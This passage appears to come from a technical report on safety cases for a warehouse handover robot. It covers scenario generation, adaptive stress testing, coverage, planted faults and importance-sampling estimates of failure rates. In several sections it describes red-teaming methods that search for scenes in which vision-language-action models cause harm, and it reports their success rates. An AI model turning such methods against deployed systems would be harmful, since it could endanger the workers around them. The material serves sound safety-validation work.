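Ratiu and colleagues stress that a claim can be false even when its indicator stays within its threshold, and that a large safety case has too many claims to measure them all. They propose additional indicators that check the existing ones, for example by counting losses that occurred without warning from any lower-level indicator. If a worker's hand is injured in a month when every leading indicator looked normal, the manufacturer was measuring the wrong things or too few of them.

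### "The robot passed one million scenarios"

Suppose the robot's maker tells an assessor only that the robot passed one million generated scenarios. That number seems large for a target of no more than one hazardous contact in 100,000 handovers. Koopman, Kane and Black, in *The Insufficient Testing Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019), calculate that a car needs 255 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that deaths occur no more than once in 85 million miles, a third of that distance. By the same rule, 300,000 real handovers without a hazardous contact would support the robot's target, if they were representative of normal use.

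Generated scenarios are not such a sample, and the sentence omits most of what an assessor needs. The list below draws on the scope of UL 4600 and Koopman's criticisms of simulation evidence.

| What is missing | Why it matters for the handover robot |
|---|---|
| The claim | "Passed" could mean no hazardous contact, or only that the worker received the part |
| How the generator chose the scenarios | A million small variations on one covered hand are far less varied than a million different handovers |
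| The match with the operating domain | Runs with adults who stand still provide no evidence about children in the shop |
| Simulator credibility | A simulated arm that brakes too quickly makes contacts look gentler than they are |
| Tool qualification | An error in the scoring program could record crushed fingers as passes |
| The software version | Developers may have retrained the arm policy after half of the runs |
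| Earlier failures and fixes | The robot may have passed only after developers corrected it on the same scenarios |
| Other evidence | Nobody may have measured contact forces on the real robot or analysed dropped loads |
| Indicators for use | The manufacturer might not notice if the claim became false after delivery |

Earlier failures deserve particular attention because of the "pesticide paradox" that Koopman, Kane and Black describe. When developers keep fixing a system until it passes a set of tests, it is free only of the faults those tests can find.

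A perfect score should also make the assessor suspicious of the search, since the generator may be poor at finding failures. A record of 400 failures, with their causes, the fixes and the results on new scenarios, would be more persuasive.

The manufacturer could replace the sentence with a narrower claim, such as "Version 7 of the arm policy stopped within 5 millimetres of touching a partly covered hand in all 20,000 runs of a new test set, in a simulator whose stopping distances matched measurements to within 1 millimetre." An assessor can check each part of this claim and look for defeaters.

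### Would a numerical pass mark be better?

UL 4600 sets no numerical thresholds, so a critic could object that it lets weak arguments pass. Koopman and Widen's *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) acknowledges that the standard leaves the creator of the safety case to define "safe". The robot's maker could decide that one hazardous contact in 10,000 handovers is acceptable, argue neatly for that figure and have an employee confirm that the case is complete. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, explains in its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) that its own standards, by contrast, must set a minimum level of performance that clearly separates compliant products from the rest. It describes UL 4600 as process-focused.

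But thresholds can also admit weak evidence. A manufacturer can meet a threshold of one million scenarios with a million easy ones. NHTSA warns that a premature standard might measure the wrong thing and create an unreliable sense of security. It cites its own air brake requirements, which made trucks stop in much shorter distances without locking their wheels. Manufacturers effectively had to install antilock devices, which proved unreliable, and some trucks lost their brakes entirely. A federal appeals court invalidated the requirements.

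Even a threshold based on real use can be misleading. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Koopman, 2025) notes that every software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience, and that companies have an incentive to select favorable evidence. Koopman and Widen write that an acceptably safe vehicle has to meet several criteria at once, including not shifting risk onto vulnerable people. The shop robot could meet an average limit of 1 hazardous contact in 100,000 handovers and still injure children far more often than that.

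Although the reply shows that a number can't replace an argument, a good argument still needs numbers, which developers of automated vehicles can get by combining UL 4600 with other standards. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) pairs it with ISO 5083, which adds risk criteria and validation metrics. For the handover robot, ISO 10218 and ISO 13849-1 provide figures for contact forces and the reliability of safety functions, but neither gives an acceptable rate of hazardous contacts.

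The objection is strongest when the assessor works for the manufacturer. UL 4600 does not cover what level of risk society should accept, so an assessor who applies only this standard may have little basis for rejecting a rate of 1 in 10,000. Customers can partly address this problem by agreeing on a maximum rate with the manufacturer before testing starts and giving an outside assessor access to the whole safety case.

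## Generating scenarios and showing what was searched

Suppose the maker of the handover robot has agreed on a maximum rate of hazardous contacts and wants to include adversarial test results in the safety case. The assessor will ask which situations the scenario generator could produce, which ones it did produce, and how likely it was to find a failure that existed. The test team has to plan for these questions before the first run, because it can't reconstruct runs it didn't record.

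### Setting up the campaign

The team first chooses the parameters, which are the features of a handover that the generator may vary. Five parameters would be a reasonable start for the warehouse, and the limits below are illustrative.

| Parameter | Limits | Basis for the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's path | Any approach from the front or side, with up to three changes of direction | Film of workers passing parts to one another |
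| Walking speed | 0 to 2.5 metres per second | The same film, plus a margin for someone in a hurry |
| Lighting | 50 to 1,000 lux | Light-meter readings in the loading bay and main hall |
| Object | 40 parts, each within its manufacturing tolerance | Parts list and drawings |
| Sensor delay | 20 to 120 milliseconds | Timing logs from the real robot |

The limits should exclude only events that can't happen in the operating domain, not rare ones. If the fastest worker on film walked at 1.9 metres per second, a limit of 1.9 would exclude jogging, which may be too rare to appear in the footage.

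Individually plausible values can combine into an impossible scene, such as one where a worker's elbow passes through a shelf. Huck and colleagues therefore restrict their search with workflow constraints. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that repairs faulty scenes instead. If the instruction is to pick up the bowl next to the plate and the generator has put the two far apart, a program moves them just enough to match the instruction. It also lowers the scene's score according to the size of the correction, which makes the generator less likely to propose such scenes. The log then has to contain the repaired scene, because the controller was tested on that one.

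Limits on an object's shape are harder to set. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that bends digital models of objects by moving some surface points and holding others still, searching for shapes that a robot arm would fail to handle. For 22 household objects, the success rate in grasping fell by an average of 76.3% relative to the original shapes, or by 58.3% when the team capped the average distance the points could move. An assessor needs to know the limit to interpret either figure. The team also 3D-printed two of the altered plugs from a separate insertion task, and a real arm's success rate fell from 90% to 22.5% with one and 55% with the other, over 40 trials each.

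Next, the team defines failure, preferably before it sees any results. It can start with a limit on contact force, but some harm depends on more than a single moment. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes harm that happens at once, harm that builds up through repetition and harm that depends on the order of events. In a handover, these could be a blow above the force limit, a part that repeatedly scrapes the same hand, and a gripper that opens after the worker has pulled the hand away. Scoring each moment separately would miss the last of these, because every successful handover also ends with an open gripper.

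Zhang and colleagues placed a risky object near the path of a simulated arm. They then moved it up to ten times, each time towards the point where the gripper had passed or closed nearest to it. The intended harm occurred in an average of 64.9% to 95.5% of trials, depending on which of six vision-language-action models was tested. In some trials the harm occurred and the arm still completed its task, so a score based only on task success would have counted them as passes.

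The budget has to cover repeated runs as well as new scenes, because a learned controller may not act the same way twice. If the arm fails in 1 of every 10 runs of a scene, there is a 66% chance that four runs will all pass, but only a 0.5% chance that fifty will. However, 3,200 runs cover 800 scenes at four runs each and only 64 scenes at fifty. A sensible compromise is to run every scene four times, then give fifty runs to the worst scenes and to a random sample of those that looked safe.

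Finally, the team logs every run, including passes, crashed simulations and scenes that the program repaired. Each entry needs the parameter values, the score, whether the safety monitor was active, and the versions of the controller, simulator, generator and scoring program. It also needs the random seed, the number a program uses to generate its "random" choices. If the controller and the simulator both draw their randomness from that seed, the team can replay the run without a full recording. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, recommend giving authorities the complete matrix of tests and results for each requirement, with an explanation of how the manufacturer compiled it.

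### Choosing a search method

The methods differ in what the team has to supply and in what it gets back.

| Method | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Limits, and ideally how often each value occurs | Runs spread across the operating domain |
| Optimisation | Limits and a danger score | The most dangerous scenarios found |
| Adaptive stress testing | A failure definition, a measure of near misses and a probability model of disturbances | The most likely path to failure found |
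| Diversity search | A danger score and the features in which scenarios should differ | A grid of dangerous scenarios of different kinds |
| Language model | A written description of the robot, its surroundings and its requirements | Scenario files with descriptions |
| World model | Starting images and the robot's movements | Predicted video of what happens next |

Random sampling is the simplest method and the easiest to defend, because no algorithm steers it towards failures, but it is slow when failures are rare. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2020) write in *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* that it is often not viable for identifying hazards in robot cells, because there are too many possible situations. It is still worth using for some of the tests, as a baseline for checking whether a more sophisticated search finds more failures.

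Optimisation uses earlier results to choose the next run. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (Awasthi, Imran and colleagues, 2025) describes a common version. The tester starts with two to five runs per parameter, so 10 to 25 for the handover robot, spread evenly over the permitted ranges. A statistical model fitted to these results predicts the danger score of every untested scenario and how uncertain each prediction is. The optimiser then picks a scenario that is predicted to be dangerous or whose prediction is very uncertain, runs it, updates the model and repeats. In tests of a program that plans a car's movements on a straight two-lane highway, this method found each cluster of failures with roughly 10 to 100 times fewer simulations than testing every combination on a grid.

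Optimisation needs a score that rises as a run gets closer to failure. If every run without contact scores zero, a run in which the arm misses a hand by a millimetre scores the same as one in which it misses by a metre.

### Adaptive stress testing

An optimiser that only maximises danger may return a worker who dives at the gripper. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most likely way to reach a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, state the objective as

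maximise *p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) × *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ₋₁ | *s*ₙ₋₁), subject to *s*ₙ ∈ *E*

Here *s* is the state of the whole simulation at each time step, and *x* is the disturbance at that step, such as a change in the worker's speed or a sensor error. The term *p*(*x* | *s*) is the probability of that disturbance in that state, or the probability density for continuous quantities, and *E* is the set of failure states. The product is the likelihood of the whole sequence of disturbances, and the condition is that the sequence ends in a failure.

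A reinforcement learning program chooses the disturbances. At each step it receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability as a reward, so less likely disturbances reduce the total more. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the sum of these rewards increases with the product in the formula. The program also receives a bonus if the run ends in a failure, and otherwise a penalty equal to the miss distance, which measures how far the run was from failing. The bonus has to be large enough that the program first looks for any failure and only then for a more likely one.

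For example, the arm might hit a worker who lunges forward or one who hesitates three times. The lunge has a probability of 1 in a million. Each hesitation has a probability of 0.05, so the three together have a probability of 0.000125. If everything else is equally likely, the path with the hesitations is 125 times as likely as the one with the lunge, so the method would rank it higher. It is also more useful to an engineer, who would find it hard to dismiss as too unlikely to matter.

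The result is only as reliable as the probabilities used to find it. If the team guesses how often workers hesitate, the choice of "most likely" path is also a guess. A single path also doesn't give the failure rate, which depends on all the paths that lead to failure.

The main precedent comes from aviation, where Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X for the US Federal Aviation Administration. ACAS X is a family of systems that track nearby aircraft and instruct pilots to climb or descend when there is a risk of collision. The researchers took 100 starting situations from a statistical model of American air traffic and ran 2,000 iterations of the search on each. In 18 of the 100, the search found a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

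Some of these cases showed plausible weaknesses. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the seconds a pilot needed to react, so the aircraft told to climb was now the lower one and climbed towards the other. Other cases occurred only if a pilot steered against the instruction before obeying it, which pilots don't normally do. For the 82 situations where the search found no near collision, the team couldn't tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. The results went to the developers to guide the design and help them assess the risk.

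Stress testing was only one part of validating ACAS X. Lee and colleagues cite a separate comparison on more than 75 million simulated encounters, in which ACAS X had a 17% lower probability of a near collision than the older system. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the technology and its route to approval, the developers of one version also flew 279 scripted encounters and then evaluated the system in ordinary operation for nine months. The review adds that stress testing gives no guarantee, because it may not cover every scenario.

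The precedent therefore supports submitting adversarial results alongside other evidence, but not certifying a robot on those results alone. The handover robot is also a harder case because it uses a neural network, whereas ACAS X looks up its instructions in a table that engineers computed in advance. ACAS X's testers could draw on nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States, while the robot's maker has only the footage of handovers it has collected.

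### Searching for different kinds of failure

Optimisation and adaptive stress testing tend to concentrate on the best result so far. Diversity search, which usually uses evolutionary algorithms, instead keeps a grid of scenarios. Each cell stands for a different kind of scenario and holds the most dangerous example found so far. The program alters stored scenarios, runs the new versions, and keeps each one if its cell is empty or holds a less dangerous scenario.

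*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) applied this to a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. One axis of its grid was the distance between the two objects the person might want, and the other was how far the person's input strayed from the best path. For the handover robot, the axes could be walking speed and the share of the hand that a sleeve covers. The grid would show an engineer whether the arm fails only with fast workers or also with slow ones whose hands the camera can't see.

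The published task closest to the warehouse handover may be one in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024), where a person sticks a label on one of three packages while a robot presses a stamp. Simulating both the person and the robot is slow, so a neural network predicts the outcome of most scenarios and the simulator checks only the promising ones. *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) used the same approach and reproduced failures in real interactions.

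Zhao and colleagues tested three vision-language-action models on tabletop tasks by varying 25 numbers, including object positions, camera angle, light and background colour. Instead of using hand-picked axes, their grid sorts scenes by the activity inside the model's network at the start of a run, condensed to two numbers. They reasoned that scenes producing different activity would probably lead to different mistakes. The two numbers keep only about half of the variation in activity, so some distinct scenes end up in the same cell.

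Each method had 3,200 runs per model, with four runs per scene. The three models succeeded in more than 96% of runs on the standard tasks, but every method found hundreds of scenes in which the models sometimes failed. An optimiser that maximised only the failure rate usually found about as many of these scenes as the diversity search, but they clustered around a few arrangements. On the most robust model, the diversity search found more failure scenes, and they were more varied. Unusual scenes that are only moderately dangerous can apparently lead the search to dangerous ones that a direct search doesn't reach.

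### Scenarios from language models and world models

A language model can turn a written description of the operating domain into scenarios, without anyone designing a mathematical search. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes such a generator for a simulated robot that must visit numbered tiles in a round room and avoid obstacles. Everything runs on one laptop. One language model writes scenarios in batches of four, a second criticises them, and the first revises them. The simulator runs each scenario 50 times. If the robot succeeds in 45 or fewer runs, collides more than 24 times or reaches less than 75% of its tiles, the program requests similar scenarios. Otherwise it requests different ones.

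The team compared 512 generated scenarios with two sets of 512 random ones. The robot completed roughly 80% of its runs in the random sets, but it completed fewer and collided more often in the generated scenarios.

However, the generator covered some kinds of scenario poorly. It usually chose the maximum number of obstacles and tiles, and it tended to place obstacles along eight compass directions. Some scenarios also exceeded the limit of ten obstacles set in the instructions. Hodge and colleagues recommend catching such errors with ordinary code, which is sound advice for any plausibility limit. They also regard random generation as a complement to their method because it spreads tests more evenly.

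An assessor can use a language model's descriptions of its scenarios as labels for sorting failures, but should judge the scenarios by their recorded layouts and results. One revised scenario was described as improving reliability. Collisions fell from 144 to 89 in 50 runs, but the number of runs in which the robot ran out of time rose from 2 to 15.

A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will develop, typically as video. It can replace the simulator as well as supply new scenes. Zhao and colleagues point out that existing tests of this kind don't search over interpretable settings in a physics simulator. That makes it hard to state what the tests covered. Video also contains no contact forces, so the handover robot's force limits would need another test.

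### What coverage measures

Coverage is the share of a list that the tests have reached. The simplest list consists of parameter cells. If the team divides each of its five parameters into ten bands, the combinations form 100,000 cells, and running at least one test in each of 95,000 cells gives 95% coverage.

Coverage measures which conditions the team tested, not how the robot performed, so 95% coverage doesn't mean the robot is 95% safe. A controller that failed every run would have the same coverage. A cell also counts as covered after one run, so a pass with a sensor delay of 112 milliseconds covers the band from 110 to 120 even if the arm fails at anything above 115. Some cells also occur more often in use than others. The 5,000 that the team missed might describe the loading bay in winter, where a third of all handovers could take place.

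The percentage also depends on how finely the team divides the parameters. If each parameter has two bands, there are only 32 cells, and 32 well-chosen runs cover them all. The same 32 runs cover 0.032% of the 100,000 cells.

A less demanding measure counts pairs of conditions, such as dim light together with a long delay. Five parameters with ten bands each have 1,000 such pairs, and each run covers ten of them, so covering every pair takes at least 100 runs. Tests that cover every pair can still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as a covered hand, a shelf behind it and a slow sensor.

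To measure situation coverage, the team lists situations that can happen around the robot, such as a second worker crossing behind the first or a worker taking the part while looking away, and counts how many the tests include. This is closer to the way people analyse hazards, and it avoids running tests on combinations that make no difference. But a situation that nobody listed doesn't lower the percentage. Two teams could both report 95% with very different lists, so the assessor has to review the list itself.

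Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that the remaining risk is unknown even at 100% coverage. They cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation, so fixing such faults hardly lowers the risk.

Coverage is still useful for showing gaps. An empty cell for dim light and long sleeves is a specific reason to doubt the safety case, and the team can run the missing tests in an afternoon. The most informative report gives the number of runs and failures in each cell and an estimate of how often those conditions occur in the warehouse.

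### Planting faults to test the generator

Coverage doesn't show whether the generator would have found a failure in the places it searched. The team can test this by running the generator on controllers with known faults. Op den Camp and de Gelder write that test results are useful in a safety case only if the manufacturer validates the tools behind them, including those that generate scenarios.

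A separate group would prepare, say, 20 faulty versions of the handover robot's controller. In some, a few added lines of code could make the arm ignore a hand that is more than 60% covered, or open the gripper 0.2 seconds too early. For others, the group could retrain the policy without any examples of gloves, which gives less control over the fault but makes it more realistic. The group should confirm that each fault can cause a failure within the campaign's limits, because otherwise no generator could find it. The people who run the generator shouldn't know what the faults are, and each version should get the same budget as the real campaign.

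The original controller may also fail, so not every failure counts as a detection. The group can replay each failing scenario on the original controller several times. If the original reliably passes and the altered version fails, the planted fault is the likely cause. Lee and colleagues built a similar comparison into a version of adaptive stress testing that looks for cases where one system fails and another doesn't.

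Suppose the generator finds 19 of the 20 faults. The observed detection rate is 95%, but 20 faults are a small sample. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the detection rate *q* at which a generator would find 19 or more with a probability of only 5%:

20*q*¹⁹(1 − *q*) + *q*²⁰ = 0.05, and so *q* ≈ 0.78

The team can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, a detection rate of at least about 78%. If the generator had found all 20, the bound would be 86%. For the team to claim a detection rate of at least 95%, the generator would have to find 59 out of 59.

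Even this claim holds only for faults like the planted ones. People tend to plant faults they can imagine, and those are often easy to trigger. In a campaign of 20,000 runs, random sampling would almost certainly find a fault that appears in 1 of every 1,000 scenes, but it would have only an 18% chance of finding one that appears in 1 of every 100,000. The team should therefore plant both common and rare faults, report them separately and run random sampling on the same set. It should also closely examine the one fault that the generator missed, since it may reveal a class of failures that the search can't reach.

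Published robot studies contain only partial versions of such a test. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) trained a simulated person to provoke unsafe situations and tried it on six industrial workplaces with different hazards. Awasthi and colleagues first tested a full grid of driving scenarios to locate the clusters of failures, then checked whether their optimiser found each cluster. This is a good check when running a full grid is practical, which usually requires few parameters and a fast simulator.

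### How a campaign can mislead

Impossible scenarios inflate the number of failures. For example, one trigger that Hodge and colleagues list is a tile behind a gap narrower than the robot. No controller could reach the tile unless there were another way round. For every serious failure, the team should ask whether any reasonable controller could have avoided the harm. If none could, the scenario may still reveal a hazard in the workplace layout, but it is poor evidence about the arm policy. Other failures result from errors in the simulator, which only a comparison with the real robot can reveal.

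A failure definition can also hide harm. Zhao and colleagues set a scene's score to zero if the model failed in all four runs, because they wanted successful runs to retrain the model on. That is reasonable for collecting training data, but in a safety campaign it would steer the search away from scenes in which the arm hurts someone in every run. A manufacturer that reuses a research tool therefore has to check its scoring rule closely.

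Many copies of one failure make a search look more thorough than it was. To find the copies, the team can correct one suspected cause, for example by uncovering the worker's fingers, and rerun all the failures. Those that disappear probably share that cause, and the team can report them as one finding with many examples. This works better than sorting failures by appearance, which helps only a little because two scenes can differ in wall colour and fail for the same reason.

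Stopping early, by contrast, makes the controller look safer. Awasthi and colleagues could end a search once it had found every known cluster, but a team testing a new robot doesn't know the clusters in advance. Zhang and colleagues stopped adjusting a scene as soon as the intended harm occurred. This proves that a failure exists but leaves worse versions of it unexplored. The handover team should fix its budget in advance and report how many new causes appeared in each thousand runs. If the last thousand still produced new causes, the search ended too soon. If they produced none, the team should restart from different scenes with a different method before treating that result as evidence, because an optimiser can get stuck.

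## Estimating a failure rate from a search for failures

Suppose an adversarial campaign on the handover robot consists of 20,000 runs, and 400 of them (2%) end in a hazardous contact. That 2% isn't the failure rate in the warehouse, because the generator selected these scenarios for danger. At 60 handovers an hour, a robot that failed in 2% of them would cause more than one hazardous contact every hour, and nobody would deploy it.

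That rate has to weight each situation by how often it arises. Zhao and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that scenario-based testing of automated vehicles needs a statistical foundation, write it as a sum. If the team sorts all possible handovers into groups that don't overlap, the rate is

θ = θ₁*s*₁ + θ₂*s*₂ + … + θₖ*s*ₖ

where θᵢ is the failure rate within group *i* and *s*ᵢ is the share of real handovers that belong to it. A campaign provides some information about the failure rates, although even within a group the search favours the worst scenes. It provides none about the shares.

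### Counting handovers without a failure

The simplest way to bound the rate involves no search at all. The team draws *n* handovers independently from the operational distribution and checks that none fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is never more than e^(−*np*). For 95% confidence, the team wants this chance to be at most α = 0.05:

e^(−*np*) ≤ α, and so *n* ≥ ln(1/α)/*p*

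The natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3, so engineers often call this the rule of three. It gives the earlier figures of about 300,000 failure-free handovers for the target of 1 in 100,000 and about 1.5 million hours without an occurrence for the ISO 21448 rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. One robot running day and night would take 171 years to accumulate those hours.

The 95% means that a robot that misses the target has less than a 5% chance of passing, not that a robot that passed is 95% likely to meet the target. Robots that meet the target can also fail the test. One with half the permitted failure rate passes only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of it passes 74% of the time. The team can make it easier for good robots to pass by allowing one failure, but it has to decide this beforehand and run about 475,000 handovers instead of 300,000.

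Estimating the failure rate takes far more runs than bounding it. If the true rate *p* is 1 in 100,000, the team needs about 10 million runs to see 100 failures, and even then the standard error is 10% of the estimate. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) states that the number of runs needed for a given relative accuracy grows in proportion to 1/*p*, so a robot that fails one-tenth as often needs ten times as many runs.

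A proof that covers part of the operating domain would reduce the number of test runs needed. He and colleagues suggest formally verifying a set of scenarios first and sampling only the rest. If the manufacturer could prove that no hazardous contact is possible in 90% of handovers, the allowable failure rate in the remaining 10% would be 1 in 10,000, and 30,000 failure-free runs there would be enough. Such a proof is more realistic for the monitor's limits on speed and force than for the arm policy.

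### Sampling danger more often and correcting for it

Importance sampling makes it possible to concentrate on dangerous scenarios and still estimate the rate in use. The team draws scenarios from a distribution *g* that favours danger, and gives each result a weight that undoes the favouritism. If *f*(*x*) is the probability of scenario *x* in real use and *I*(*x*) is 1 when the run fails and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *n* runs is

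θ̂ = (1/*n*) Σ *w*(*x*ᵢ) *I*(*x*ᵢ), with *w*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*)

A scenario that the team samples 250 times as often as it occurs therefore counts for 1/250 of a failure.

For example, a sleeve covers the worker's fingers in 1 of 500 handovers, but the team samples covered fingers in half of its 10,000 runs. Each run with covered fingers therefore has a weight of 0.002/0.5 = 0.004. If 50 of these 5,000 runs fail and none of the others do, the raw share of failures is 0.5%, while the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.004/10,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁵.

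The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average over many repetitions, because *g* cancels out:

Σ *g*(*x*) × [*f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*)] × *I*(*x*) = Σ *f*(*x*) *I*(*x*) = θ

The cancellation requires *g*(*x*) to be above zero wherever the robot can fail in real use. If the generator can't produce a condition, such as a wet floor, the estimate leaves out failures in that condition, however the samples are weighted.

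Large weights also make the estimate sensitive to single failures. In the example, a run with an uncovered hand has a weight of 0.998/0.5, or almost 2. One such failure among the 10,000 runs would make the estimate eleven times as high. The team learned a lot about covered hands by focusing on them, but it learned less about everything else as a result.

Scenarios from an adversarial search usually can't be reweighted to estimate a failure rate, because the optimiser picks each one based on all the earlier results, and the probability of each pick is unknown. The practical order is to search first, use the failures to design a sampling distribution *g*, and then draw fresh scenarios from *g*.

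### When a failure region is missing

Importance sampling can underestimate the failure rate without any visible sign. Suppose the position of the worker's hand follows a normal distribution, and the arm fails when the hand is at least 4 standard deviations to the left or right of its usual position. The true failure rate is then 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. If the search found only the failures on the right and the team centres its sampling there, nearly every estimate will be about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, half the true value, so repeating the estimate is unlikely to reveal the error.

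Strictly speaking, this estimator is still unbiased, because the normal distribution gives every position some probability. But its expected value is correct only because it includes runs that reach the failures on the left, each with a weight of about 26 billion. Fewer than one run in a quadrillion would reach them, so no one will ever see such a run.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this result. As failures become rarer, the true relative error of such an estimate grows exponentially, while the error that the team can calculate from its own data stays modest. The paper also demonstrates this in an experiment with two failure regions and 30,000 runs. A simple version of the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly moves the sampling towards the failures found so far, concentrated on one region. It underestimated the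 failure probability by about 50%, yet its calculated relative error was below 5% in most settings. Multilevel splitting, which copies the runs that come closest to failure and continues from there, underestimated the probability by 30% to 40%.

A narrow error bar is therefore poor evidence that the search was complete. The planted faults and coverage records from the campaign are more relevant because they help show whether the generator could have reached other regions. The team can also mix some ordinary scenarios into *g*. If a tenth of the runs come from the operational distribution, no weight can exceed 10, and a region the search missed can still appear in those runs in proportion to how common it is.

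### Bounds that allow for an incomplete search

Arief and colleagues propose a method that gives an upper bound on the failure rate even if the search found only some of the failures. It assumes what they call orthogonal monotonicity, meaning that if a scenario causes a failure, so does every scenario that is at least as extreme in all respects. Any scenario milder in all respects than a known safe one is therefore safe, and the method treats everything else as a possible failure. A neural network smooths the boundary of the set of possible failures, with its threshold adjusted so that no real failure can end up on the safe side. The method then finds the most likely scenario in each part of the set and samples around all of these scenarios.

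The team tested this on a simulated car that follows another for 60 seconds while the leading driver changes acceleration at random every 4 seconds. To check whether the crash rate was below 10⁻⁸, the method needed about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds, compared with an estimated 3.7 months for ordinary sampling. A simpler version without the neural network also gave valid but looser bounds, and it had to center its sampling on 5,644 points instead of 42.

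The assumption is hard to justify for the handover robot. A car that crashes when the car ahead brakes hard will very likely crash when it brakes harder. But a worker who walks faster isn't always in more danger, because the arm can also press a part into the hand of a worker who is slow to take it. A learned controller may also fail at 60% sleeve coverage and succeed at 80%, for no apparent reason. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that the method's guarantee doesn't hold in such cases. They also assume normally distributed randomness, and their car followed a standard driving formula rather than a trained network. The method may well be useful for the monitor, which responds predictably to distance and speed.

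### A worked estimate for the handover robot

Without a certified method, the team can still combine a search with ordinary sampling. Suppose the search finds a troublesome region, in which a sleeve covers the worker's fingers, the light is dim and the sensor delay exceeds 100 milliseconds. The team estimates from film and timing logs that this combination occurs in 1 of 10,000 handovers.

The team writes down the exact boundaries of the region, sets the search results aside and starts new runs. Inside the region, it draws 10,000 scenes in proportion to how often they would occur there, and 300 fail. Outside the region, it draws one million handovers from normal use, and none fails.

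The failure rate inside the region is about 3%, with a standard error of √(0.03 × 0.97/10,000) ≈ 0.0017. The one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.03 + 1.645 × 0.0017 ≈ 0.0328. For the runs outside the region, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/1,000,000 on the failure rate.

| Part of the operating domain | Share of handovers | Upper bound on failure rate there | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
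| The region | 1 in 10,000 | 3.28 × 10⁻² | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Everything else | 9,999 in 10,000 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | | | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

Each bound has at most about a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one of them is too low is at most about 10%. The team can therefore claim with at least 90% confidence that the total rate in simulation is no more than 6.3 × 10⁻⁶, which meets the target of 10⁻⁵. If the assessor wants 95% confidence in the total, the team can calculate each bound at 97.5% confidence. The total then rises to 7.0 × 10⁻⁶, which still meets the target.

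The two contributions are almost equal, but they have to be reduced in different ways. Most of the region's contribution comes from failures observed in the simulator, so more runs would lower it only from 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ to about 3.0 × 10⁻⁶, and reducing it further would require a better robot. The other contribution comes only from the limited number of runs, and ten million runs without a failure would cut it to 3 × 10⁻⁷.

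The least well-supported number in the table is the region's assumed frequency of 1 in 10,000 handovers. If the region is three times as common, it contributes 9.84 × 10⁻⁶, and the total of 1.28 × 10⁻⁵ exceeds the target. The claim fails if the region occurs more often than about 1 in 4,700 handovers, and the team would need a lot of film to rule that out. If the combination appeared 5 times in 50,000 filmed handovers, the 95% upper bound on its frequency would be 2.1 in 10,000. The total would then be 9.9 × 10⁻⁶, which just meets the target, but the guaranteed joint confidence would drop to 85% because there would now be three bounds that could be wrong.

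The search barely improves the upper bound in this case. If the team had drawn one million handovers from normal use instead, about 100 would have fallen inside the region and about 3 would have failed. The 95% upper bound would have been 7.8 × 10⁻⁶, which also meets the target. The search is useful because it shows where the risk is and which assumption the claim depends on. When the manufacturer considers the shop, it can see that a higher share of covered hands would invalidate the claim. With only three failures in a million random runs, it might never have noticed that they had a common cause.

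He and colleagues divide the possible error in such a bound into error from limited sampling, error in the model of the robot and error in the model of its surroundings. All the confidence levels above account only for the first. The threefold mistake about the region's frequency is an error in the model of the surroundings, and more simulated runs wouldn't reveal it. The calculation also leaves out any real failure that the simulator can't produce.

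### Are chosen tests better than random ones?

A search may still be the better way to make the robot safer, even if random sampling is better for measuring how safe it is. Software engineers similarly distinguish debug testing, which looks for faults to fix, from acceptance testing, which measures whether a product is good enough. Zhao and colleagues compare the two approaches by the failure rate that remains after developers have fixed whatever the tests found, and conclude that neither is always better.

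To apply their model to the robot, suppose the team sorts handovers into 100 groups and can do 10,000 runs. Only one group contains failures, and the arm fails in 1 of every 100 scenes there. If the team spreads its runs evenly, that group gets 100 of them, and the chance of missing the fault is 37%. If the team instead samples at random from normal use, the chance depends on how common the group is. A group that makes up 0.1% of handovers gets about 10 runs, and the team misses the fault 90% of the time, while one that makes up 10% gets about 1,000 runs, and the team almost never misses it.

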